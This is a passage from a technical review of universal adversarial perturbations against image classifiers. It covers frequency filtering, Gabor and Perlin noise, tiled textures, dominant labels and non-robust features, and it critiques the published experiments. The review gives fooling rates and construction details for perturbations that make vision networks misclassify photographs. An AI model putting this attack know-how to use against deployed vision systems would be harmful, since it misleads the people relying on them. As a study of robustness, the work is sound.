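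This is an inference from the mathematics of convolution, and the sources don't test it on the GoogLeNet perturbations, but it has some indirect support. Park and colleagues shifted targeted perturbations across the image, wrapping the ends round, and measured how often the network still chose the target class. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect, while single-image perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% once shifted by more than eight pixels. A universal perturbation's effect therefore still depends partly on its exact position, but less than a single-image perturbation's does, as the inference requires.

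A direct test would compare the power spectra of the five perturbations. If the explanation is right, the same frequencies should be strong in all five, and only the positions of the crests should differ.

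## Frequency measurements and patterns drawn by formula

According to the convolution argument, perturbations should contain waves, but the frequency of those waves depends on the trained weights. Researchers have looked for the frequencies that fool networks in two ways. Some restrict an optimised perturbation to part of the spectrum and count how many photographs the network still misclassifies. Others replace the optimised perturbation with a texture generated by a short formula, without using the network's gradients. If texture itself misleads these classifiers, a formula texture should fool them too.

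### Removing frequencies from optimised perturbations

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, built a frequency filter into the attack. The UAP passes through the filter before it is added to the photograph, so the optimisation can use only the frequencies that remain. Their high-pass filter for VGG-19 removes every wave that completes fewer than 30 cycles both across and down the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, the remaining waves repeat at least every seven or eight pixels horizontally or vertically. The filter removes only about 7% of all frequencies, but these contain most of a photograph's energy.

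With a per-pixel budget of 10, the fooling rates on ImageNet were:

| Network | Unfiltered UAP | High-pass UAP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| VGG-16 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| VGG-19 | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | 78.4% |

Broad shading therefore contributes little to most of these perturbations. The comparison may slightly favour the high-pass versions, because the published algorithm clips the pattern to the budget before filtering it, and filtering can push some pixels over that budget.

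The researchers then tried the reverse, either penalising rough patterns during optimisation or passing the UAP through a low-pass filter. The fooling rate dropped markedly in both cases. They conclude that UAPs that fool networks on most images are "a strictly high-frequency" phenomenon, and that networks are highly sensitive to fine detail.

A test with hybrid photographs supports the second half of that conclusion. Each hybrid combined the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another, and people mostly see the coarse picture. The cut was at 12 cycles per picture, so the fine part included everything that repeats more often than every 19 pixels, some of it fairly coarse. VGG-19 correctly classified 23% of photographs from the fine part alone and 16% from the coarse part alone. In the hybrids, it gave the fine picture's label 16% of the time and the coarse picture's label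 only 0.9% of the time, even though the two parts were almost equally informative on their own.

### Why a universal perturbation might avoid low frequencies

Steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, may help explain the fine detail. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to turn a secret image into a faint perturbation, and another to recover the secret image from an arbitrary photograph with that perturbation added. The perturbations had strong fine detail, although the training objective did not require it.

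In a simpler version, the researchers made the first network only divide the secret's pixel values by ten. The second network learned to recover the secret from this faint copy alone, but failed when the researchers added a photograph. This is probably because the faint copy and the photograph both have their energy at low frequencies, so the network can't separate them. A fine pattern avoids this overlap. With the full system, the average error per pixel in a recovered natural image was 1.9 when the covering picture was a flat colour, 3.5 when it was a photograph and 98 when it was random noise, which has energy at every frequency.

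A UAP similarly has to override the content of thousands of different photographs, and that content would interfere with it most at the frequencies where photographs are strong. The analogy is incomplete because the second network was trained to decode its perturbations, whereas classifiers aren't trained to respond to UAPs. But it suggests that the patterns depend on the photographs as well as the network.

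By the same reasoning, photographs with a lot of fine detail should resist UAPs. A perturbation designed to make VGG-19 label photographs "red panda" worked on about 40% of those in the most resistant classes and 100% of those in the least resistant. The resistant classes have repetitive patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, and the vulnerable ones have plain surfaces, such as a white washbasin.

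The broader evidence for this relationship is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measure frequency content by the entropy of an image's spectrum:

E = −Σ P log P

Here P is most naturally read as each frequency's share of the total energy, and higher entropy means that the energy is spread more evenly. The formula ignores where in the spectrum the energy lies. The fine row + − + − + − + − has all its energy at one frequency, so its entropy is zero. The broad row + + + + − − − − has energy at two frequencies and an entropy of about 0.6 bits, so by this measure it has more high-frequency content than the fine row. Entropy is a reasonable proxy for photographs, whose energy starts at low frequencies and can only spread upwards, but it could be badly wrong for a UAP made of fine stripes.

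The researchers ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by entropy and by attack success, and reported a cosine of 0.68 between the two rankings. If the ranks run from 1 to 1,000, two unrelated rankings would have a cosine of about 0.75. Subtracting the average rank first would make the cosine an ordinary correlation, and 0.68 would then be substantial, but the paper doesn't mention this step.

### Frequency bands and their appearance

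In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) divided the spectrum more finely and described what each part looks like. They cut the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and wrote each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns. Two numbers from 0 to 7 label each pattern by how fast it varies vertically and horizontally. Patterns whose numbers add up to 3 or less form the low band, 4 to 10 the middle band, and 11 to 14 the high band.

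The attack adapts the 2017 algorithm, but replaces the per-pixel budget with a separate limit for each of the 64 patterns. The limits follow a model of human contrast sensitivity and are twice the smallest change that a person would notice. They range from 6.3 for the patterns people see most easily to 68.8 for the finest one. Squaring and adding the limits shows how much each band could change a typical pixel if the attack used its whole allowance:

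| Band | Number of patterns | Largest typical change per pixel | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6.7 levels | Mainly colour shifts |
| Middle | 44 | 13.7 levels | Textures with spirals |
| High | 10 | 17.9 levels | Sparse but locally intense marks |

When the attack could use several bands, their patterns appeared side by side, as if someone had added them together.

A middle-band perturbation fooled ResNet-50 on 84.9% of photographs, slightly above the 84.2% for an ordinary UAP. The rate rose to 91.7% with the middle and high bands together and to 93.6% with all three. Deng and Karam report that the middle band alone did far better than the low or high band alone.

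The middle band beat the high band despite having a smaller allowance, so its allowance can't explain the result. The number of patterns might, since the middle band contains 44 of the 64. The low band had fewer patterns than the middle band and only a quarter of its energy allowance, so its weak result doesn't show that a low-frequency perturbation of equal size would fail. The advantage over the ordinary UAP wasn't measured at equal size either, because with all bands in use, the limits allow a typical change of up to 23.5 levels, compared with 10 for the ordinary UAP.

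Low frequencies also helped less when a perturbation was applied to other networks. For four of the five source networks, the version without the low band had a slightly higher average fooling rate across all the networks tested, even though that average included the source network, where the version with all bands was always stronger.

### Single waves

Tsuzuku and Sato used a pure wave, the simplest texture a formula can draw, as a perturbation. The attacker chooses only its horizontal and vertical frequencies. A brute-force search adds each wave to a small batch of photographs and counts how many predicted labels change, so it needs only the network's predicted labels, not its weights or scores.

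For ImageNet, the researchers chose one frequency for all four of their networks. The comparison with random noise and with the best of the 2017 perturbations, all at a per-pixel budget of 10, gave these fooling rates:

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Best 2017 UAP | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

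A wave specified by two numbers and a budget is therefore about two-thirds to three-quarters as effective as an optimised pattern. This comparison slightly overstates the wave's relative effectiveness, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their UAPs for separately trained networks, and a UAP computed for these four would have been stronger. At a budget of 20, the wave fooled the networks on 62% to 76% of photographs.

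On smaller datasets, the researchers chose the frequency separately for each network. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same small size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. On it, the chosen waves fooled four networks on 72% to 96% of pictures, while noise fooled them on 13% to 26%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, no wave had much effect on three of the four networks, even at a budget of 30. So the vulnerability also depends on the training pictures and isn't a necessary consequence of convolution.

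Changing one pixel by the full brightness range fooled almost no network. On ImageNet, comparing this with a wave across the whole picture is unequal, because the single-pixel perturbation is far shorter. On CIFAR's tiny pictures, the two have similar lengths (at most 440 for the pixel and about 390 for the wave), so the wave's greater effect comes from how the change is arranged.

Tsuzuku and Sato also trained fully connected networks on the same small datasets. In most cases these networks had none of the convolutional networks' sensitive frequencies, so photographs full of waves are evidently not enough to produce the weakness. This result fits the convolution argument well, although fully connected networks probably also classify such pictures less accurately, so the two kinds of network differ in more than their design.

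On the small images, the convolutional networks were sensitive to hundreds of mutually orthogonal waves. The five GoogLeNet perturbations would require a shared stock of about that many patterns, although the ImageNet networks may be sensitive to a different number.

### The dispute over high frequencies

Findings seem to disagree on whether high or low frequencies matter more. Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks are relatively robust to high frequencies and sensitive to low and middle ones. The 2017 UAPs for six networks also had their energy at the frequencies where single waves were effective. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) also places the important frequencies for ImageNet in the lower and middle range, but for single-image perturbations. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024)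 describes the high-frequency and low-frequency findings as contradictory.

Much of the contradiction comes from the boundaries. Take the stripe + + − −, which repeats every four pixels and completes 56 cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide:

| Study | Rule | The stripe counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | High means at least 30 cycles in either direction | High |
| Deng and Karam | Middle means block patterns whose numbers add up to 4–10 | Middle |
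| Maiya and colleagues | Low means the coarser half of the 64 block patterns | Low |

Of the 44 patterns in Deng and Karam's middle band, 43 are fine enough to pass the high-pass filter, so a UAP made of spirals in the middle band could also be "strictly high-frequency."

Some disagreement remains after this correction. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to the ImageNet validation photographs and mapped a ResNet-50's error rate for each frequency. Their map covers waves of up to 31 cycles in each direction, nearly the same region that the high-pass filter removes. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies in this region. The waves had at least the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 10 levels, which is fairly large, but coarse patterns can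 clearly cause errors at about that size.

Zhang and colleagues reply that Yin and colleagues mainly studied single-image perturbations. This is a fair answer to the earlier paper's analysis of adversarial examples, but not to its map, which comes from adding the same wave to every photograph with only the sign chosen at random. The two results are compatible if we drop the word "strictly". An optimised UAP still works without the coarsest 7% of frequencies and loses strength when it has to be smooth, but that doesn't make coarse waves harmless.

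The most effective frequencies also depend on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues restricted an attack to one of the 64 block patterns at a time, with a separate perturbation for each picture, and measured how much accuracy a ResNet-18 lost. Finer patterns were more effective on CIFAR-10, while coarser patterns were more effective on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a version with smaller pictures. The researchers saw the same contrast with other network designs, other image sizes and a limit on the perturbation's total length, so they attribute it to the dataset. They argue that the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency arose because so many experiments used CIFAR-10.

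*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same for TinyImageNet but finds that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both low and high frequencies. It also reports that perturbations shift towards low frequencies when the network relies more on those frequencies. This fits Krishnamachari's finding that the dataset is only one of several influences.

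The most consistent interpretation of UAPs on ImageNet is that convolutional networks are most vulnerable to textures that repeat every few pixels. These textures are finer than the broad shading in photographs but coarser than the finest pattern that pixels can represent.

All of these tests of universal patterns used convolutional or fully connected networks. Vision transformers would need a different measurement from a split into high and low frequencies, because their UAPs can contain a tile that repeats in every 16-pixel square. The repeating tile has its energy at multiples of 14 cycles across the picture, and averaging over a broad band would hide those peaks.

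### Perlin and Gabor noise

Procedural noise is a family of formulas that computer artists use to draw marble, wood grain or clouds. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) noticed that the patterns these formulas draw look like published UAPs, and used two kinds of procedural noise to test whether the patterns also act like UAPs.

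Gabor noise starts from a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos(2π(x cos ω + y sin ω)/λ)

Here λ is the distance between stripes, ω is their direction, and σ sets how quickly they fade. Adding up copies of the patch placed at random points gives a texture that covers the picture.

Perlin noise starts with random slopes at the points of a grid and interpolates between them to produce a landscape of smooth hills and valleys. Finer copies of the landscape add detail. Co and colleagues replaced each height S with sin(2πφS), which turns the hills into winding bands like the contour lines on a map. A larger φ gives more, thinner bands.

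The cleanest results come from a follow-up on Gabor noise alone. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, drew 1,000 patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at a per-pixel budget of 12. The median fooling rates were:

| Network | Random noise | Gabor noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% |
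| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% |

The random noise in this experiment changed every value by the full 12 levels, so no Gabor pattern within the same limit could be larger overall. The researchers also drew the Gabor settings at random, so the patterns weren't fitted to the network. Since neither size nor fitting can explain the difference, texture is the remaining explanation.

ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so general fragility doesn't explain the results either. The patterns that worked best on VGG-19 also worked unusually well on the other two networks, as we would expect if the networks had learned similar filters.

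The 2018 experiments by Co and colleagues used a larger budget of 16 and five networks. Their error rates include mistakes the networks make on clean photographs, so they overstate the patterns' effect. Inception v3 mislabels 22.3% of clean photographs, and its median error rose to 27.0% with random noise, 49.1% with Gabor noise and 57.7% with Perlin noise. The best Perlin pattern reached 73.2% on Inception v3 and 86.7% on VGG-19. The same paper's figure of 98.3% is the share of photographs that VGG-19 mislabelled with at least one of 1,000 Perlin patterns, not the error rate for a single pattern.

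When the researchers tuned the Perlin settings on 50 to 500 photographs, the resulting patterns caused errors on 70% to 73% of new photographs, no better than the best of the 1,000 patterns with randomly chosen settings. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the average precision of YOLO v3, a network that locates objects as well as naming them.

Gabor patterns with wider stripes caused more errors on all five networks, while Perlin noise with thinner bands caused more errors on the four networks without adversarial training. Both trends could arise if an intermediate spacing is the most harmful and the random settings produced many Gabor patterns that were too fine and many Perlin patterns that were too coarse. Co and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also use "frequency" to mean how often edges follow one another, which differs from the frequency of a wave.

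The fifth network was a version of Inception-ResNet v2 trained on adversarial examples. Perlin noise still made it fail more often than random noise did, but the thin-banded patterns were less effective against it. Co and colleagues suggest that its adversarial training examples were mostly fine-grained.

### Repeating one small texture

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*. They used the network's gradients to optimise a small tile, but built the UAP entirely from identical copies of it.

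The idea came from a UAP for ResNet-50 whose corners looked like coral and which the network labelled "coral". It fooled the network on 80.3% of photographs. The researchers then edited the UAP without using optimisation. Copying a piece of one corner over the less distinctive centre raised the rate to 81.1%, and four copies of a smaller piece raised it to 84.3%.

They then varied the number of copies systematically, with a per-pixel budget of 10 and 1,000 photographs for the optimisation:

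| Copies per side | Tile width | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 pixels | 80.3% | 82.4% | 66.1% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 112 pixels | 87.2% | 90.4% | 78.8% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 56 pixels | 89.9% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 28 pixels | 92.7% | 86.6% | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 14 pixels | 78.5% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 7 pixels | 54.0% | 79.4% | 51.2% | 74.7% |

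The unrestricted search could have produced any of the tiled patterns, because each is within its budget. Its lower fooling rate means it either stopped at a poor solution or overfitted its 1,000 photographs. The usual optimisation therefore doesn't reach the most effective UAP, and a repeated small texture comes closer. Tiling also improved transfer, raising the share of photographs on which the ResNet-50 perturbation fooled VGG-19 from 53% without tiling to 80% with eight copies per side.

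Huang and colleagues attribute the decline beyond eight copies to the shrinking number of values the optimisation can adjust. A tile seven pixels wide has only 147, compared with 150,528 for the whole picture. Those 147 values are still enough to fool VGG-19 on 79% of photographs.

The tile width also sets a minimum frequency. With 32 copies, the pattern repeats every seven pixels and can't contain a longer wave, apart from a uniform colour, so these results are another test of fine textures alone. VGG-19 remained highly vulnerable to them, but ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were much less so. When the limit was on the perturbation's total length rather than on each pixel, 16 copies usually worked best, so the ideal texture size also depends on the type of limit.

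### Same frequencies, different arrangement

Measurements of frequency content leave out phase, the position of each wave's crests, which matters for some textures as well as for shapes. For example, Deng and Karam's high band contains sparse, intense marks, and the distribution of its pixel values has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Many high-frequency waves with random phases would give a bell-shaped distribution, so the optimisation must have lined up the crests at certain places. A power spectrum would not distinguish this pattern from filtered noise.

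An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that networks can react differently to patterns with the same frequency spectrum. They made random noise that matched the average strength of artificial fog at every frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures containing it. If only the spectrum mattered, the network should have coped better with fog. Instead, its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a normally trained network. The training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves, so it had worked as far as frequency was concerned. Fog also lowers a picture's contrast, which additive noise doesn't reproduce, so the fog and the noise may differ in more than phase.

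The corresponding control for UAPs keeps the strength of every wave in an optimised perturbation but shifts the crests at random. Gabor noise approximates this control because it has a narrow range of frequencies and a random arrangement. On VGG-19, it fooled the network on 55.5% of photographs in the median case and 71.4% in the best, whereas optimised UAPs exceed 90% at a smaller budget. A crest arrangement that suits the network, colour, and a better choice of frequencies may each account for part of this gap. Colour was important in the automaton experiments.

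### Does the optimisation use the same weakness?

Textures such as waves, Gabor noise and Perlin noise can fool a convolutional network even if nobody fitted them to that network. The visible texture in UAPs must therefore have some effect of its own. An optimised UAP may still work for a different reason, because a classifier can fail in many ways and the search may exploit one that the formulas miss.

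The 2017 UAPs have their energy at the frequencies where single waves are effective, which is some evidence for a common cause. Co and colleagues report that the patterns that most disturb a network's early layers look like Gabor and Perlin noise, and that the filters in those layers often resemble Gabor patches. They infer that procedural noise activates many low-level feature detectors at once.

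Optimised UAPs send many photographs to a few dominant labels, but most formula textures seem to push photographs out of their own class without steering them into a particular other one. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns and 80% of the Perlin patterns in the 2018 experiments, the most common wrong label applied to no more than about a tenth of the photographs. There were exceptions. With one Gabor pattern, for example, Inception v3 gave the label "window screen" to 38% of the photographs it got wrong.

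The tiling experiments separate these two effects within optimised perturbations. Huang and colleagues aimed some of their tiled patterns at chosen classes. On VGG-19, a "golf ball" perturbation with two copies per side changed the label of 72% of photographs, and the network labelled 47% of photographs "golf ball". With 16 copies per side, the perturbation changed 75% of the labels, but the network labelled only 0.2% of photographs "golf ball".

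## Tests of whether the patterns carry class features

The finely tiled "golf ball" perturbation shows that a pattern can make a network misclassify photographs without being evidence for the class it was meant to produce. Several groups have proposed that ordinary UAPs are themselves features, each raising the network's score for one class regardless of the photograph it is added to.

The proposal is that a UAP contains features the network uses as evidence for a class, even if a person would not. If this is right, the network should produce much the same output for the UAP alone as for a photograph with the UAP added.

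### Comparing the logits of a photograph, a perturbation and their sum

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested this on VGG-19 with three inputs: a photograph, a perturbation, and the two added together. Each input produces 1,000 logits. The researchers then measured how closely the logits for the sum follow the logits for each part, using the Pearson correlation:

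r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The covariance on top is positive when classes that score high in one list also tend to score high in the other. Dividing by the two standard deviations keeps r between −1 and 1, so the overall size of the logits makes no difference. An invented network with four classes shows how it works:

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
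| Photograph | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.32 |
| Perturbation | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 6 | −8 | 8 | −6 | |

The network assigns the photograph to class 1 and the sum to class 3, which is also its answer for the perturbation alone.

To check the measure, the researchers first added together pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". When they repeated this with 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases. In 96% of those cases, the label came from the photograph with the higher correlation.

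As expected, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels to the photograph left a correlation of 0.91 between the photograph and the sum, while the noise alone had little correlation with the sum.

A UAP aimed at "sea lion" gave nearly the opposite result, although it changed no pixel by more than 10 levels. The logits for the photograph plus the UAP followed those for the UAP alone, and their correlation with the photograph's logits was close to zero. The photograph had about as much influence on the network's output as noise has when added to an ordinary photograph. This result led to the slogan that UAPs are features and "images behave like noise to them". A short version of the work by Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned the slogan into its title, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*.

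With 1,000 classes, the correlation is unlikely to reflect only the logit that the attack pushed up. If the other 999 logits were unrelated, a target logit ten standard deviations above the rest in both lists would produce a correlation of only about 0.09, and thirty standard deviations would produce less than 0.5. The loss function raised only the target's logit, so nothing in the attack required the other logits to agree.

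The logits for an untargeted UAP also correlated more strongly with the logits for the sum than the photograph's did, but by a smaller margin. The logits for a single-image perturbation correlated only weakly with those for the sum, and less than the photograph's did, even though the label changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a UAP contains a feature by itself, whereas a single-image perturbation forms one only in combination with its photograph. This agrees with Jetley and colleagues' finding that certain patterns raise a class's score by a similar amount in almost any image.

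The main analysis uses one randomly chosen photograph and one target class, with further cases in a supplement. It also describes the network's response without explaining it. A UAP must override thousands of photographs to succeed, so its success almost implies some dominance over the photograph. The correlations also show that the override extends to the network's outputs for all classes, and that the perturbation produces the same response without a photograph.

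### Targeted perturbations made from unrelated photographs

If photographs are only background to the perturbation, it shouldn't matter much which photographs the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues computed UAPs for eight target classes with four collections of photographs, the object collections ImageNet, COCO and VOC, and Places365, which contains scenes. The table gives the average share of ImageNet test photographs classified as the target class, at a per-pixel budget of 10.

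| Photographs used in the attack | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The choice of image collection changes the result by at most about seven percentage points. The target class matters more, with standard deviations of 5 to 17 points across the eight classes. An attacker can evidently produce a "sea lion" perturbation from pictures of streets and kitchens, so the sea-lion content must come from the network's weights.

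The background still matters somewhat, because plain white images and random noise gave weaker perturbations than photographs did. A UAP has to work when added to images with content, and white images have none. This is a narrower claim than "images behave like noise", since actual noise was a poor substitute for photographs. Blank images did work for the automaton patterns, but that attack was designed to disturb early layers and had no target class.

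Zhang and colleagues could find patterns resembling sea lions in these UAPs when they looked closely. The perturbation for VGG-19 made that network label 76% of photographs "sea lion" and made the closely related VGG-16 do so for 45%. It also changed 35% to 54% of the labels on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, but those networks labeled no more than 0.02% of photographs "sea lion". So if the pattern is a feature of sea lions, it is one that the VGG networks learned and the other three did not.

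### Why untargeted perturbations have dominant labels

A targeted UAP carries evidence for a class because the attacker optimized it to produce that class. Dominant labels under untargeted attacks are a stronger test of the proposal, because those attacks are optimized only to change the network's original prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested in 2017 that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so a photograph pushed out of its own class is likely to land in one of them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues examined this idea on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021). Their UAP changed the labels of 97.4% of the validation photographs and sent 90.1% of all photographs to "brain coral". If this happened because "brain coral" fills most of image space, random noise should often lead there too. But under noise strong enough to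 change 42.7% of the labels, only 50 of the 50,000 photographs were labelled "brain coral", no more than the class's ordinary share.

This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a label's frequency is proportional to the volume of its region. The 2017 paper didn't make that specific claim, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Adding noise also tests only images close to each photograph, mostly in directions that have little effect on the network. "Brain coral" could still be unusually easy to reach along the few directions that matter.

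A second experiment is harder to reconcile with large regions of any kind. The researchers computed UAPs from photographs of a single class. These fooled the network almost as often as UAPs made from all classes, and repeated runs usually gave the same dominant label. But the dominant label changed when the researchers used photographs of a different class, even though the regions of image space were the same.

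Their own explanation is that the network's response to the UAP overwhelms its response to the photograph. When they ranked the classes by the logits for the UAP alone, the ranking almost exactly matched the one for the average logits of all perturbed photographs. They also averaged the activity in every channel at each layer and compared the response to the perturbed photograph with the responses to the clean photograph and the UAP alone. It was closer to the response to the clean photograph in the first few layers, but closer to the response to the UAP in most later layers, especially the deepest.

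A small calculation suggests why an untargeted attack should settle on one class. Suppose each of ten photographs has a different runner-up class, with a logit 4 below the correct class's, and every other class has a logit 6 below. Suppose also that each class has its own direction in image space, that these directions are perpendicular, and that one unit of perturbation along a direction raises that class's logit by 1. A perturbation of length 7, divided equally among the ten runner-up directions, raises each runner-up's logit by 7/√10, or about 2.2, and fools the network on none of the photographs. A perturbation of the same length along one class's direction raises that class's logit by 7 and fools the network on all ten. A perturbation of limited length can therefore fool the network on more photographs by concentrating on one class, even when that class isn't the runner-up for most of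 them.

The calculation also explains why the particular class can depend on small details. If several classes are about equally suitable, the optimisation will use the rest of the budget on whichever class gets ahead early.

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, made dominance the explicit aim. Instead of looking for a perturbation that changes labels, they looked for one to which the network responds in the same way with or without a photograph behind it, by bringing the logits for the two cases into line. They call the share of photographs that take the pattern's own label its dominance ratio. With a per-pixel budget of 10, the dominant classes and ratios were:

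| Network | Pattern made with ImageNet photographs | Pattern made with COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | sock, 84.1% | church, 85.2% |
| VGG-19 | common iguana, 92.9% | common iguana, 87.9% |
| ResNet-152 | theater curtain, 84.4% | theater curtain, 84.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | carton, 77.5% | theater curtain, 74.3% |

These patterns were also excellent UAPs, with a fooling rate of 97.4% on VGG-16. Optimising for dominance therefore produces perturbations as strong as those from optimising for changed labels. Zhang and colleagues had tried nearly the same objective in 2021 and found it weaker, with a fooling rate of 80.2% against 90.2% on ResNet-152. Ye and colleagues reached 94.2% on the same network, possibly because they optimised for longer.

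VGG-16's dominant label was "brain coral", "sock" or "church", depending on the loss and the photographs, so no single class always dominates that network. But VGG-19 and ResNet-152 kept their dominant classes when the photographs changed, so the choice of class isn't arbitrary.

Ye and colleagues describe the patterns they found as regular textures, which look meaningless beside a natural image, although the networks assign them to a class with 94% to 100% confidence. A pattern can therefore be both a texture and evidence for a class. Brain coral, for example, is covered in winding grooves much like the bands in many UAPs, so a network that recognises it by those grooves will also respond to a swirl. This explanation fits the classes "church" and "carton" less well.

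Whether a UAP fools the network also appears to depend partly on the photograph. Zhang and colleagues computed two UAPs for VGG-16 in separate runs, which failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 photographs. The two groups had 1,028 photographs in common, compared with about 34 expected if the failures were independent. As with the "red panda" perturbation, the resistant photographs tended to contain repetitive patterns.

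### Non-robust features in single-image perturbations

So far, "feature" has meant any pattern that raises a class's score in a particular network. In a stricter sense, a feature must also predict the class in real photographs. A network might treat a swirl as evidence for "sock" by accident, or because photographs of socks contain a faint version of it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the distinction between robust and non-robust features its usual form. For a problem with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that f is positively correlated with the label. It is robust if this average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to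 every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition.

For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.8 for one feature and the adversary can lower it by 0.3. The average is still 0.5, so this feature is robust. Another feature averages 0.2 and the adversary can lower it by 0.5. Its average becomes −0.3, so it now points to the wrong class. Standard training does not discourage a model from using the second feature, because the feature improves accuracy on unaltered images.

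To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "cat".
2. Compute a small single-image perturbation that makes a trained network answer "cat".
3. Add it to the photograph and store the result with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
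5. Test the new network on clean photographs with their correct labels.

A person would see a dog labelled "cat", a ship labelled "frog" and so on. The visible objects no longer predict the labels, so only the perturbations connect the images to their labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should do no better than chance (10% for CIFAR-10) on clean photographs. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

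| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row comes from a harsher version in which, for instance, every dog picture is labeled "cat". The visible dog then predicts the label "cat" during training, so a network that learned from it would call real dogs cats in the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

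Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on such a dataset. The original perturbations transferred best to the designs that learned most from the dataset, as one would expect if transfer depends on networks learning the same non-robust features.

This is strong evidence that single-image perturbations contain patterns that genuinely predict classes, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately from perturbations that use non-robust features. The question for UAPs is which of these two groups they belong to.

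### Where the signal in a universal perturbation lies

Park and colleagues first checked whether the visible parts of a UAP cause the misclassification, because the network might be responding to something other than the patches that people recognise. They then ran the same relabelling test on targeted UAPs.

The researchers cut 64 randomly placed squares, each 80 pixels wide, from every perturbation. Under a limit on total length, some squares are much stronger than others, so the researchers scaled them all to the same length before adding them one at a time to the test photographs. The squares that most often produced the target class were also those in which a person could best recognise it, a property they call semantic locality. The researchers judged the recognisability themselves, but they chose the squares at random and ranked them by measured effect, which is much better than picking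 out striking examples.

The rest of the perturbation also contributes to the attack. When Park and colleagues blanked out the weakest squares of a perturbation with a per-pixel budget, or replaced them with copies of the strongest, the success rate fell. Copying a good piece of texture had helped Huang and colleagues, but their perturbation only had to change labels, whereas this one had to push images into a particular class.

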